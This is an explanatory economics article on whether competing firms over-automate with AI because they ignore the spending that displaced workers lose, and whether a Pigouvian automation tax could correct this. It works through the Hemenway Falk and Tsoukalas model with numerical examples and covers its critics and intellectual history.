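# Aggregate Demand Externalities of Automation and the Case for a Corrective Tax

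## Wages, spending and corrective taxes: the ideas needed

A company that replaces an employee with software saves the employee's wage minus the cost of the software. The employee then has less to spend, and nearly all of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. Economists call this an aggregate demand externality, meaning that a decision changes total spending, and with it other firms' sales and employment, but whoever makes the decision has no reason to take those effects into account. Some economists conclude that competing firms automate more than is good even for themselves, and that a tax on automation can correct this. Others reply that falling prices, lower interest rates and new jobs already correct it.

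In a hypothetical market shared by twenty equal firms, one firm pays a support worker $50,000 a year. It finds software that does her job for $10,000 a year, so it dismisses her and saves $40,000. She replaces $20,000 of her wage with a worse job and some unemployment benefit, so her income falls by $30,000. If she spends half her income on the twenty firms' products, their total sales fall by $15,000. The firm that dismissed her has a twentieth of the market, so it loses $750 in sales.

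Even for the twenty firms taken together this is a good bargain, $40,000 gained against $15,000 lost. Trouble starts with jobs that software does only slightly more cheaply. Suppose the software for another $50,000 job costs $40,000. The firm saves $10,000, loses $750 and goes ahead, while the other nineteen lose $14,250 between them. When all twenty firms do the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $15,000. (The sum counts a lost dollar of sales as a lost dollar of profit, which is right if firms go on making as much as before and sell it for less.)

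An externality is an effect of one party's decision on others for which the decider neither pays nor is paid. The usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou. It charges for each unit of an activity an amount equal to the harm that unit does to others, which here is $14,250 for each job replaced. A firm facing this tax would still automate the job that saves $40,000, but not the one that saves $10,000.

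A corrective tax also does some harm, as Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) illustrate in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* with a tax on alcohol. Insured drivers do not bear the full cost of their accidents, so a small tax that reduces drinking does good. Each further increase also stops some drinking that was worth more to the drinker than it cost to produce. The right rate is the one at which the next increase would do as much harm as good.

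Whether total spending falls at all depends on who gets the money the firm saves. The $40,000 may go to the firm's owners as profit. The effect on spending then depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. If a worker spends 90 cents of an extra dollar and a shareholder spends 40, moving $1,000 from the worker to the shareholder cuts spending by $500. If both spend the same share on the same goods, demand does not change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, first assume that owners spend nothing on the sector's goods and relax this later. The figures above are based on the same initial assumption.

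### Price effects and real losses

A loss of $14,250 to nineteen firms may or may not be a loss to society. Greenwald and Stiglitz set out the traditional distinction between technological and pecuniary externalities. In a technological externality, one party's action directly affects another's well-being or profit, as when a factory's smoke dirties a laundry's sheets. A pecuniary externality works only through prices. When a new bakery opens and bread falls from $4.00 to $3.90, the older bakers lose ten cents on every loaf and their customers gain that amount. Some customers now buy an extra loaf, but they gain next to nothing from it because they were already close to buying it at the old price. The gains and losses cancel, so there is nothing for a tax to correct.

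The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model are in a similar position to the older bakers. They keep producing the same output, so when displaced workers spend less, the price falls. Much of the dispute is about whether buyers gain what the firms lose.

Greenwald and Stiglitz traced the effects of small taxes in general equilibrium, where all prices, wages and incomes adjust together. They found that the cancelling breaks down, and price effects have real consequences, wherever there are monopolies, distorting taxes, imperfect information or missing markets. They add that information is imperfect and markets are missing in "for practical purposes, all economies", so some tax or subsidy that could make everyone better off almost always exists. This very general result does not identify automation as the thing to tax, and they say that they ignore the politics by which governments would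 choose the tax.

Missing insurance is the case closest to a displaced worker's. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, give insurance on people's earning ability as an example of a missing market. They construct an economy with two groups of producers, each making a different good, and two equally likely states of the world. Nobody can insure against the bad state. Producers choose methods that are too cautious, and each ends up with an expected utility of 1.2091. If all of them took somewhat more risk, prices would shift and everyone's expected utility would rise to 1.2106, a gain of about a tenth of one percent. With other numbers, producers take too much risk instead. The example proves that harmful price effects exist, but it is not evidence that they are large.

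When wages or prices adjust slowly, which economists call nominal rigidity, a fall in spending can also lower output and employment. If a fish market cuts its price until the last crate is sold, a shortage of customers lowers the price sellers get and buyers pay, but people eat as much fish as before. A café with a printed menu keeps its prices fixed, so when customers are scarce it makes less coffee and sends a waiter home, who then has less to spend. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) shows that demand externalities cause trouble only when competition is imperfect or prices are rigid, and not when everyone can sell any amount at the going price.

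### Tasks, displacement and new work

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, yet most people of working age still have jobs. Economists usually explain this with the task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, meaning machines and software. Suppose an insurer handles each claim in ten steps, all by hand. Automating three of them displaces the people who did those steps, which is the displacement effect. It also makes claims cheaper to handle. If the insurer then cuts its premiums and sells more policies, it needs more people for the other seven steps. This productivity effect may or may not outweigh the displacement.

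Even when automation raises wages, it always reduces workers' share of the value produced in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. New tasks in which people have the advantage, such as checking software's decisions or handling appeals, push the share back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. By their reading of American industry data, displacement had sped up and reinstatement had weakened over the three decades before they wrote.

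The amount of work that cheaper output restores depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, report from earlier research that automation can raise employment in an industry if demand for its product is elastic, meaning that sales grow by a larger percentage than the price falls. David Ricardo gives a much older example in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If the same workers can make four times as many stockings, but buyers want only twice as many, half of the workers must find other work.

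Gries and Naudé also noticed that growth models that included AI concentrated on what the economy can produce, and almost none allowed total spending to fall short of it. The automation argument concerns that shortfall and draws on ideas older than the task model.

### From Ricardo to the big push

In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that workers who left the stocking trade would find other work, since the capital that had employed them still existed and its owners would want to use it. He now thought that machinery could hurt workers as a class, and he gave an example. A capitalist owns £20,000 and spends £13,000 of it each year on wages. His men produce £15,000 worth of food and necessaries, which leaves him £2,000 of profit to live on. One year he has half of the men build a machine. At the end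 of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes the same £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages, so his demand for labour has fallen by more than half.

Ricardo's workers suffer because the fund for paying them has shrunk, not because firms lack customers. He came closer to the modern argument when he described a clothier who installs machinery, has fewer workers to feed and so buys less from farmers, who can then no longer buy his cloth. But he expected the farmers to move their capital into goods that still had buyers. He also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more, and the new savings to employ as many people as before. He warned governments that the "employment of machinery could never be safely discouraged in a State", because capital would go abroad. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate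 of Wages* (1830), accepted Ricardo's case as one of only two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower the general level of wages.

Theorists of underconsumption, including Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi in 1819 and John Hobson towards the end of the century, argued in different ways that an economy cannot sell everything it makes if it pays its workers too little and the rich save too much. The orthodox answer was that savings do not sit idle, since somebody borrows and spends them. A related modern idea is secular stagnation, which Gries and Naudé trace to Alvin Hansen in 1939. In secular stagnation, people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates drift down, and output stays below what the economy could produce.

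In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026), John Ganz explains that Karl Marx thought competition forces firms to do things that make sense for each firm but are ruinous for the system as a whole. Ganz reads *The AI Layoff Trap* as expressing this idea in the language of conventional economics, though he concedes that Marx's own account was more complicated and involved labour, value and profitability. He finds the closer match in John Maynard Keynes, who argued that a wage cut helps a single employer but harms all employers if they all make it, because customers' spending comes from wages. Ganz considers a tax too timid and wants society to coordinate investment instead.

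Formal models of demand spillovers came out of development economics, where the concern was too little investment. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan considered a shoe factory in a poor country. Its workers would spend most of their wages on other goods, so most of the demand it created would go to other firms. Too little would come back to the factory, and nobody would build it. If many industries started up at once, each one's workers would buy from the others. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, used a model of imperfect competition to show that industrialising many sectors together can be profitable for all of them even when no sector could break even alone.

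Shleifer and Vishny (1987), in *The Efficiency of Investment in the Presence of Aggregate Demand Spillovers*, had already shown how these spillovers affect a single investment decision. A dollar of profit at one firm raises total income by more than a dollar, because other firms' profits rise too. The investing firm ignores this effect, so under reasonable conditions private investment is too low. They call the effect a pecuniary externality, but it still causes inefficiency because the firms in their model have market power.

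Cooper and John found the common structure in models of this kind. Let V(eᵢ, e) be one firm's payoff when it chooses a level of activity eᵢ and all the others choose e. There is a spillover if V changes with e, and it is negative if more activity by the others makes the firm worse off. There is strategic complementarity if a higher e makes it more profitable for the firm to raise eᵢ. A spillover alone makes the outcome inefficient. Complementarity makes it possible for an economy to have a good equilibrium and a bad one and to get stuck in the bad one, which they call a coordination failure. It also produces a multiplier. In their example, each of two sectors spends half of its income on the other's goods, so an extra dollar of outside spending on each sector raises each sector's sales by 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two dollars.

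Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their mechanism the "mirror image" of the big push. Firms in the big push invest too little because they ignore the demand they create, while firms in the automation model automate too much because they ignore the demand they destroy. The policy implications also differ. In the big push, a firm that trusts the others to invest will want to invest too, so a credible public plan might be enough. In the automation model, the spillover is negative and there is no complementarity. Rivals' layoffs cost a firm the same amount whatever it does, and a firm certain that its rivals will hold back still gains by automating, so talking to one another would not help.

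### Why the question returned in 2026

On 22 February 2026 CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay written with the investor Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. It describes "a scenario, not a prediction", in which American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its peak. Companies lay off white-collar staff and spend the savings on more AI. The staff then spend less, sales weaken, and companies buy still more AI to protect their margins, in a loop with "no natural brake". Falling sales do not slow these purchases because AI is replacing payroll. For example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The essay calls output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates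 through the real economy "Ghost GDP". In the scenario, the government considers a tax on the computing that runs AI models. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's market dip to the essay. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported that the trading firm had issued a rebuttal by 26 February.

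The scenario was persuasive partly because real layoffs were happening. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff the same month, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, of the University of Pennsylvania and Boston University, released their formal model on 2 March. They asked why firms that can all foresee the fall in demand do not restrain automation themselves. They wrote in their abstract that, of the policies they compared, "Only a Pigouvian automation tax" could remove the excess. The revised version that Ganz quoted in August no longer included the word "only".

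## How competing firms can automate more than is good for all of them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single sector, such as customer support or bookkeeping, to show why foresight does not protect firms. In the model, N equal firms each decide once, at the same time, how much of their work to give to AI.

### Costs, spending and profit

Each firm has L tasks, and each task yields one unit of the sector's product whether a person or AI does it. A person does a task for the wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves the firm s = w − c. Firm i chooses the share αᵢ of its tasks to automate, where 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

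Some tasks are harder to automate than others. A support firm can have software reset passwords almost at once, but may need months of engineering before software can settle a disputed bill. The model therefore includes an integration cost, which rises with the square of the automated share. A number k sets how steeply it rises. The firm's total cost is

Cᵢ = L(w − sαᵢ + ½kαᵢ²)

and integrating one more task costs kαᵢ, which is almost nothing for the first task and k for the last.

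Suppose there are seven firms, each with one unit of work (L = 1) that it can divide as finely as it likes. The wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so the saving s is 0.7, and k is 1. A firm that automates nothing has costs of 1. A firm that automates half of its work saves 0.35 and spends 0.125 on integration, so its costs are 0.775.

The sector's customers are of two kinds. People who work elsewhere spend a fixed amount A on its product. The sector's own workers spend a share λ of their income on it. A worker who loses a task to AI recovers a share η of the lost wage from a new job or from transfers, and therefore loses (1 − η)w. If ᾱ is the average automation rate across the firms, total spending is

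D = A + λwLN − ℓLNᾱ, where ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

and ℓ is the spending that disappears when a firm automates one task. In the example A is 10, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. A displaced worker loses 0.7 and cuts her spending on the sector by half of that, so ℓ is 0.35. Before any automation, total spending is 13.5.

Automation does not change output, which is always NL units. The firms sell all of it at whatever price clears the market, D/(NL), and each takes in D/N. Subtracting costs gives a firm's profit:

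πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²)

Π₀ is the profit each firm makes when nobody automates. It equals A/N + (λ − 1)wL, or 0.929 in the example.

### Why the firms overshoot

The profit formula contains the firm's own rate αᵢ twice and the sector's average rate ᾱ once. A firm that automates one more task gets the whole of s. But it is only one of N firms, so it moves the average by only 1/N and bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It goes on automating until the integration cost of the next task has used up what remains:

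s − ℓ/N = kαᵢ, so αᵢ = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would choose a common automation rate, and the average rate would change one for one with it. They would therefore weigh s against all of ℓ and choose the cooperative optimum, (s − ℓ)/k. The competitive rate exceeds this optimum by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, the over-automation wedge.

In the example ℓ/N is 0.05. Each firm automates 0.65 of its work, while the rate that would maximise their joint profit is 0.35.

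| Share of work automated | Total spending | Price | Cost per firm | Profit per firm | Income of each firm's original workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | 13.50 | 1.929 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| 0.35 (cooperative optimum) | 12.64 | 1.806 | 0.816 | 0.990 | 0.755 |
| 0.65 (what the firms choose) | 11.91 | 1.701 | 0.756 | 0.945 | 0.545 |

If all seven firms are at 0.35 and one of them moves to 0.65, it gains 0.045 and each of the other six loses 0.015. Those six have the same reason to move. Once all seven have moved, each firm has gained 0.045 from its own decision and lost six times 0.015, or 0.09, from the decisions of the others, so it ends up 0.045 worse off than if all had stayed at 0.35.

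The loss per firm is ½kL times the square of the wedge. A small wedge therefore causes very little loss, and halving the wedge removes three quarters of the loss.

Workers lose more than owners do. Their income at 0.65 is 28 percent lower than at the cooperative optimum, while profits are about 4.5 percent lower. Since both groups lose, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess a waste rather than a transfer from one group to the other. In the cooperative optimum, workers' wages matter only as a source of sales. A planner who valued workers' income even half as much as profit would allow no automation in this example.

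In this example, firms caught in the trap still earn more than they did before AI arrived, 0.945 each compared with 0.929. By cooperating, each could have gained 0.061 instead of 0.016, so competition wastes about three quarters of what AI could have brought the owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggested in March that economists could recognise the trap by falling profits at a time of mass layoffs. But these numbers come from their own illustration, and they show profits rising during mass layoffs. Profits drop below their starting level only when firms automate more than twice the cooperative rate. With seven firms and the same cost saving, that requires an ℓ of at least 0.377.

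### Dominant strategies and the prisoner's dilemma

A firm's best rate, (s − ℓ/N)/k, is the same whatever its rivals choose, so choosing it is a dominant strategy.

A firm automates nothing if its share of the lost spending is larger than its saving. This happens when the number of firms is below the threshold N* = ℓ/s. In the example N* is 0.5, so even a monopolist would automate. The threshold matters only when AI is not much cheaper than people. If AI cost 0.8 instead of 0.3, the saving would be 0.2 and the threshold 1.75. A monopolist would then keep all its staff, but two competing firms would both start to replace theirs.

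Without integration costs (k = 0), automating each additional task is worth the same to a firm, so it automates everything or nothing. With AI again at a cost of 0.8 and seven firms, each firm earns 0.929 if they all hold back and 0.779 if they all automate. A firm that automates alone earns 1.079, and a firm that holds back alone earns 0.629. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by automating regardless of what the others do, but all of them earn less if they all automate than if they all hold back.

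Without integration costs, the dilemma disappears when AI gets cheap enough. At the original cost of 0.3, each automated task saves 0.7 and reduces spending by 0.35, so the firms would agree to automate everything, which they also do when each decides separately. Owners lose from competing only if AI costs between 65 and 95 percent of the wage. Above 95 percent no firm automates, and below 65 percent full automation maximises joint profit.

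Something similar happens if AI stays at 0.3 and becomes easier to integrate. As k falls from 1, the wedge grows from 0.30 to a peak of 0.46 at k = 0.65, when competing firms have automated all their work. Below that, only the cooperative rate can still rise, and it equals the competitive rate when k reaches 0.35. From the owners' point of view, the excess is therefore largest in the middle of the transition and then disappears, but workers keep losing income throughout.

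The seven firms would all gain from a binding agreement, but a voluntary one would not last. Suppose they agree on an automation level of 0.35 and one firm leaves. The other six, still acting as a group, now take into account six sevenths of the lost spending and settle on 0.40, while the firm that left goes back to 0.65. Compared with having no agreement, that firm would have gained 0.045 by staying but gains 0.075 by leaving, because it benefits from the others' restraint without limiting its own automation. Firms also cannot easily see how much of a rival's work AI is doing. A firm that has dismissed its staff cannot easily bring them back, so punishing it would come too late to undo the damage.

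### More productive AI and the race for market share

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that AI costs less than a worker but produces the same amount per task. They then suppose that a task done by AI yields φ units of product instead of one. If φ = 1.1, for example, software answers eleven customers in the time a person takes to answer ten.

A firm that automates more than its rivals now also has more to sell. The extra output does not bring new money into the sector, because total spending depends only on A and on workers' incomes. It lowers the price for everyone, and the firm with the most output takes a larger part of the same spending. When the firms are all at the same rate α, this adds a further reward for automating:

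D(φ − 1)(N − 1) / (N²L[1 + (φ − 1)α])

In the example, AI that is 10 percent more productive raises the rate the firms choose from 0.65 to about 0.78. None gains market share, since they all expand together. Each now earns 0.897, less than the 0.929 it earned without AI. Once AI is about 35 percent more productive than people, the firms automate everything.

The cooperative optimum stays at 0.35 throughout, because the group cannot win market share from itself. This is the basis for the March abstract's claim that "better" AI makes the excess worse. "Better" there has to mean more productive, because cheaper AI raises s for the single firm and the group alike. Even if AI were free, the wedge in the example would still be 0.30.

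The result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers spend the same total amount however cheap the product becomes, which is not true of many products. If people spent more in total on legal advice when its price fell, law firms as a group would also gain from productive software, and their cooperative optimum would rise with φ. Buyers also get about 8 percent more of the product for their money in the example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, leaves out this gain.

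### Free entry

Too much automation can persist even if it lowers profits and leads some firms to leave the market or never enter it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test this by letting firms enter for a fixed cost until one more would lose money. Entry determines the number of firms, N, but each firm still bears only 1/N of the spending it destroys. In their example, an entry cost of 0.9 supports the original seven firms, while a cost of 0.2 supports fourteen and raises the wedge from 0.30 to 0.325.

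These figures also show that once an industry has some competition, more competition adds little to the wedge. The wedge is zero for a monopolist and 0.175 for two firms, which is half of the 0.35 it approaches as the number of firms grows. By Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, an industry with a thousand firms is only slightly worse off than one with ten, although they expected the problem to be worst in fragmented industries.

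Without integration costs, the prospect of automation can keep new firms out. Suppose that workers spend all their income on the sector, so that the spending lost per automated task, ℓ, is 0.7, and that AI costs 0.8, so that the saving per task, s, is 0.2. With three firms, each would bear 0.233 of the spending lost per task, which is more than it would save, so none automates and each earns 3.33 before its entry cost. With four firms, each would bear only 0.175, so all would automate, and each would earn 2.0 instead of the 2.5 it would earn if none did. If entering costs 2.2, a fourth firm stays out because its arrival would lead all four to automate, and it would lose money. The three incumbents keep their staff and their high profits, and customers keep paying the prices of a market with little competition.

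### Falling wages

Displaced workers look for other jobs, which pushes wages down and makes AI less attractive to firms. Acemoglu and Restrepo showed earlier that this can slow automation without government help. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this simply by letting the wage fall as the average automation rate, ᾱ, rises. In their numerical illustration, the wage is 1 − 0.5ᾱ, with everything else unchanged. Competing firms now automate at a rate of 0.44, where the wage is 0.78. The cooperative rate is 0.26, so the wedge between the two rates narrows from 0.30 to 0.18. Some of the wedge remains because each firm still bears only a seventh of the lost spending.

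If wages fell to the cost of AI, firms would save nothing by automating and would have no reason to do it. Workers would keep their jobs but earn no more than the cost of the software that could replace them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably do not call this a solution.

The cooperative rate of 0.26 is where the firms would stop if they took the wage as given, but seven firms acting together would notice that automation also lowers the pay of the staff they keep. When the profit formula includes the wage rule, joint profit is highest at a rate of 0.36, where each firm earns 1.038. Competing firms choose 0.44 and earn 1.033 each, so the owners' loss from competing is about 0.005 per firm, a ninth of what it was with a fixed wage. At 0.26 each firm would earn only 1.029, so moving there from the competitive rate would make owners slightly poorer.

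Workers would still be much better off at the lower rate of automation. But the more wages fall in response to automation, the more the excess automation shifts income from workers to owners, which weakens the claim that both groups would gain from less of it.

### Fixed output, one period and equal firms

The basic model holds output fixed, so it rules out the productivity effect, in which lower costs lead firms to sell more and hire more workers. In the example, costs fall by nearly a quarter, but no firm produces more. If output could grow, the income replacement rate would probably be higher and the wedge smaller.

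Fixed output also rules out the downward spiral in CitriniResearch's scenario. Firms in the model always sell everything they can make, so people lose work only when a firm automates their tasks, never because sales are weak. A spiral would require prices or wages that are slow to fall, or some other reason for firms to cut production.

The second simplification is that everything happens in one period. Over several years displaced workers retrain, move and find better jobs, so η rises. If η rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in the example, ℓ would fall to 0.1 and the loss per firm would fall from 0.045 to less than 0.004. At η = 1 the wedge would disappear. If displaced workers ended up with better-paid jobs than before, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little, because each would capture only a seventh of the new spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possible, and mention the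 skilled jobs that data centres create, but they point to studies in which displaced workers had large, lasting earnings losses.

Early over-automation can last, because a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI will not readily go back when sales disappoint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March that each of their simplifications makes the problem look smaller than it is. That may be true of irreversible investment, but it is not true of retraining, as they noted in saying that η rises over time.

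The third simplification, equal firms, is the least troublesome. A firm with a larger market share bears a larger share of the spending it destroys. If one firm in the example had half of the market and six others had a twelfth each, the large firm would automate 0.525 of its work and the small ones about 0.67, all still well above 0.35. Firms with distinctive products, or firms that compete by setting prices, would also bear only part of the lost spending, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue this without working it out formally. They expect a smaller wedge where tasks depend on one another, since replacing the people in one step then adds little output unless the other steps keep up.

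### When workers buy little from their own sector

In the example, workers spend half of their income on the product they help to make, which few real workers do. People who answer calls for an insurer spend perhaps 2 percent of their wages on insurance and most of the rest on rent, food and transport.

With λ at 0.02, each automated task reduces the sector's sales by only 0.014. Seven competing insurers would automate 0.698 of their work, and if they cooperated they would automate 0.686. The wedge between the two shares is 0.012, and the profit the insurers lose by competing is too small to notice. An agreement among them, or a merger of all seven, would achieve almost nothing.

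The displaced workers' lost spending is still just as large, however, but it falls on landlords, grocers and bus companies instead. If workers spend 90 percent of their income across all goods, each automated task removes 0.63 of spending from the economy, of which an insurance monopolist bears 0.014. The monopolist ignores 98 percent of the loss, and a firm with a seventh of the market ignores more than 99 percent. If every lost sale counted as a loss to society, as it does for the firms in the model, the best automation rate for all sectors together would be 0.07.

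Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recognise that looking at one sector understates the effect on total demand. But a small λ also undermines their account of what causes the problem. In their model, competition between rivals leads to too much automation, while a monopolist automates the right amount. When workers spend most of their wages elsewhere, however, a highly concentrated industry ignores almost as much of the lost demand as a fragmented one, so the number of rivals hardly affects the outcome.

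If the sector is instead taken to be the whole economy, workers spend most of their income on its products, and each firm's share of the loss is close to zero. But the model also includes a fixed amount of spending, A, from outside the sector, and for a whole economy the only outside spending comes from foreign trade. The fall in demand would also depend on what owners and AI suppliers do with the money that firms save.

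### How the claims changed during 2026

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March that the tax is the only remedy for excess automation. They wrote that wage adjustments and free entry "cannot eliminate" the excess, and neither can policies including basic income, profit-sharing and upskilling. HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* put this more strongly to personnel managers, reporting that five of the six policies "failed to alter what firms actually do" and that sharing profits with workers does not change the decision to automate.

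The March model does not support that. Profit-sharing slightly lowers the model's automation rate. In the example, even giving workers all the profits would reduce it only from 0.65 to 0.61. Retraining also lowers the rate if it raises η, and it removes the wedge completely when η reaches 1. So "cannot" was too strong for upskilling even in March, unless one also assumes that displaced workers never fully recover their income.

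The paper's wording softened over successive versions. The abstract that Ganz quoted in August places the model in "a transitioning economy", which presents the excess automation as occurring before workers have found new jobs. In that version, the tax was no longer the "only" remedy, but the other policies still could not eliminate the problem. In the revision of 20 November 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the other remedies "need not" eliminate it, and that it "can survive" in general equilibrium when adjustment frictions slow the response to automation.

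"Cannot" applies to every economy the model describes, while "can survive" is true even if the excess persists in only some of them. The later claim is easier to defend, and it fits the algebra of the March version better than the March abstract did. It also gives a government less to act on, because economists must now measure how long an economy's displaced workers stay poorer and how quickly its prices and wages adjust to determine whether it has the problem.

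## Whether lost sales to displaced workers are a loss to society

When firms lose sales because prices fall, their customers keep the difference, as the bakers' customers did. The wages that firms stop paying go to the firms' owners, the company that supplies the AI or the engineers who install it. The lost sales are a loss to society only if some loss remains after counting these gains.

An old form of this objection is Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, which economists usually shorten to "supply creates its own demand". Making and selling $100 worth of bread pays out $100 in wages, rent, profit and payments to suppliers, so people always earn enough to buy what the economy produces, but they do not have to spend what they earn. In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview, the economist Seth Benzell recalled discussing Say's law around 2014, when people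 worried about industrial robots. He now suspects that it is not the whole answer.

### Albrecht's answer to CitriniResearch

Four days after CitriniResearch published its scenario, the economist Albrecht (2026) answered it with textbook principles in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He first addressed "Ghost GDP", the output that supposedly never circulates. Every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for somebody, so if a cluster of computers in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office staff, its owner receives the revenue. Labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent in the scenario, which Albrecht agrees would be a massive shift. But the money goes to owners of capital, who consume some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. The large technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

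The accounting is right, but it proves less than he suggests. Output still equals income in a slump, when both have fallen. If people try to save more than anyone wants to invest, sales drop until incomes are too low to save that much. The identity means that somebody receives the money, but that person may not spend enough to keep output where it was.

Albrecht's second point is that falling prices act as a brake on the spiral, which CitriniResearch had described as having "no natural brake". When a software company loses subscriptions, its customers' costs fall, and they can buy something else. He accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but thinks anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual dampening would fail.

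He also appealed to comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour AI can do a hundred times as much coding as a person and ten times as much care work. AI needs six minutes to provide the care a person provides in an hour, and in that time it could do coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. So it makes sense to leave care to people, even though AI is better at it.

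This shows that people will have useful work to do, but it could pay poorly. Customers will not pay a human carer more than AI care would cost them, so if AI becomes cheap and plentiful, people may work for very little. Albrecht expects that wages may fall in some tasks, and describes this as the adjustment that keeps people competitive.

Finally, he objected to generalizing from a few software companies to an economy of 160 million workers and six million firms. Even if half of all employees do white-collar work, as CitriniResearch assumed, the other half work in places such as hospitals and building sites, where change is much slower.

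Albrecht wrote four days before Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published their paper, and most of his points do not apply to their model. It has no spiral and no ghost output, and prices fall in it as he would expect. But his remark that one person's lost revenue becomes someone else's cost saving does apply, because the model's measure of welfare includes the lost revenue and leaves out the saving.

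### Gains and losses in the worked example

In the example with seven firms, the firms would automate 0.35 of the work if they cooperated, but they automate 0.65 when they compete. They produce seven units in both cases. The price is about 1.81 under cooperation and 1.70 under competition. Buyers who work outside the sector spend 10 either way, so competition gets them 5.88 units instead of 5.54. The sector's own workers get 1.12 units instead of 1.46. Competition therefore shifts about 0.34 units from these workers to outside buyers.

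Those units are worth about 0.60 to the outside buyers, nearly twice what the owners lose. The extra automation would be an improvement if only owners and outside buyers counted, but it is not one once workers' losses are included.

| Who is affected | What changes when automation rises from 0.35 to 0.65 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Lower profit | −0.315 |
| Workers | 0.34 fewer units of the sector's product | −0.60 |
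| Workers | Less money for everything else | −0.735 |
| Outside buyers | 0.34 more units of the sector's product | +0.60 |
| Everyone together | | −1.05 |

When a unit goes to an outsider instead of a dismissed worker, the gain and the loss cancel out, unless the unit matters more to the worker. The remaining loss of 1.05 comes from wasted resources. Together, the seven firms automate another 2.1 tasks, spending 0.63 on AI and 1.05 on integration, a total of 1.68. If the 30 percent of the wage that displaced workers recover comes from new jobs, and those jobs pay what they produce, the freed workers produce 0.63 elsewhere, which is 1.05 less than the resources used.

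Firms decide whether to automate a task by comparing its cost with the wage it saves. The last task they automate costs 0.95 (0.30 for AI and 0.65 for integration) and saves a wage of 1, but the displaced worker then produces only 0.30 elsewhere. When this lower output is counted, even the first task automated only breaks even, so the best automation rate in the example is zero. If displaced workers instead produced as much in their new jobs as in their old ones, raising the automation rate from 0.35 to 0.65 would bring a gain of 0.42.

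The loss to society therefore depends on what happens to the workers, and hardly at all on where they spent their wages. For the insurers in the previous section, whose workers spend only 2 percent of their wages on insurance, a charge for the sales that rivals lose would be 0.012 per task, while a charge that made firms take account of idle labour would be about 0.70. In the main example, the two charges would be 0.30 and 0.65. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas may be right that firms automate too much, but lost sales are a poor measure of the harm.

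The loss of 1.05 could also be too high or too low. If AI sells for 0.30 but costs only 0.10 to run, 0.42 of the loss is really profit for the AI supplier. Some displaced workers will value their free time or use it to look after children. But if part of their replacement income is unemployment benefit, they produce less than 0.63 and taxpayers cover the difference. If firms responded to weak sales by producing less, as they do when prices are slow to fall, the forgone output would add to the loss.

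### What owners and AI suppliers do with the money

When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax their assumption that owners spend nothing on the sector's product, they let owners spend a share of their profits on it, which can be called h. Each automated task then reduces workers' spending by ℓ, as before, but it also saves the firm s, of which owners spend hs. The demand loss per task becomes

ℓ − hs

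In the example, ℓ is 0.35 and s is 0.7. The loss falls to 0.21 if owners spend a fifth of their profits on the sector and disappears if they spend half.

This formula assumes that AI costs nothing to integrate. When firms have integration costs, owners' spending makes much less difference. If owners spend a fifth of their profits on the sector, firms automate 0.64 of their work instead of 0.65, and the cooperative optimum is still 0.35. Integration costs use up nearly all of the saving from the last tasks a firm automates, so those tasks add very little profit for owners to spend.

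Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that owners' spending cannot make up for workers' lost spending when the problem is worst, when ℓ is larger than s. If AI costs 0.8 per task, a firm saves only 0.2, and its owners would have to spend 175 percent of that saving to replace the 0.35 that workers no longer spend.

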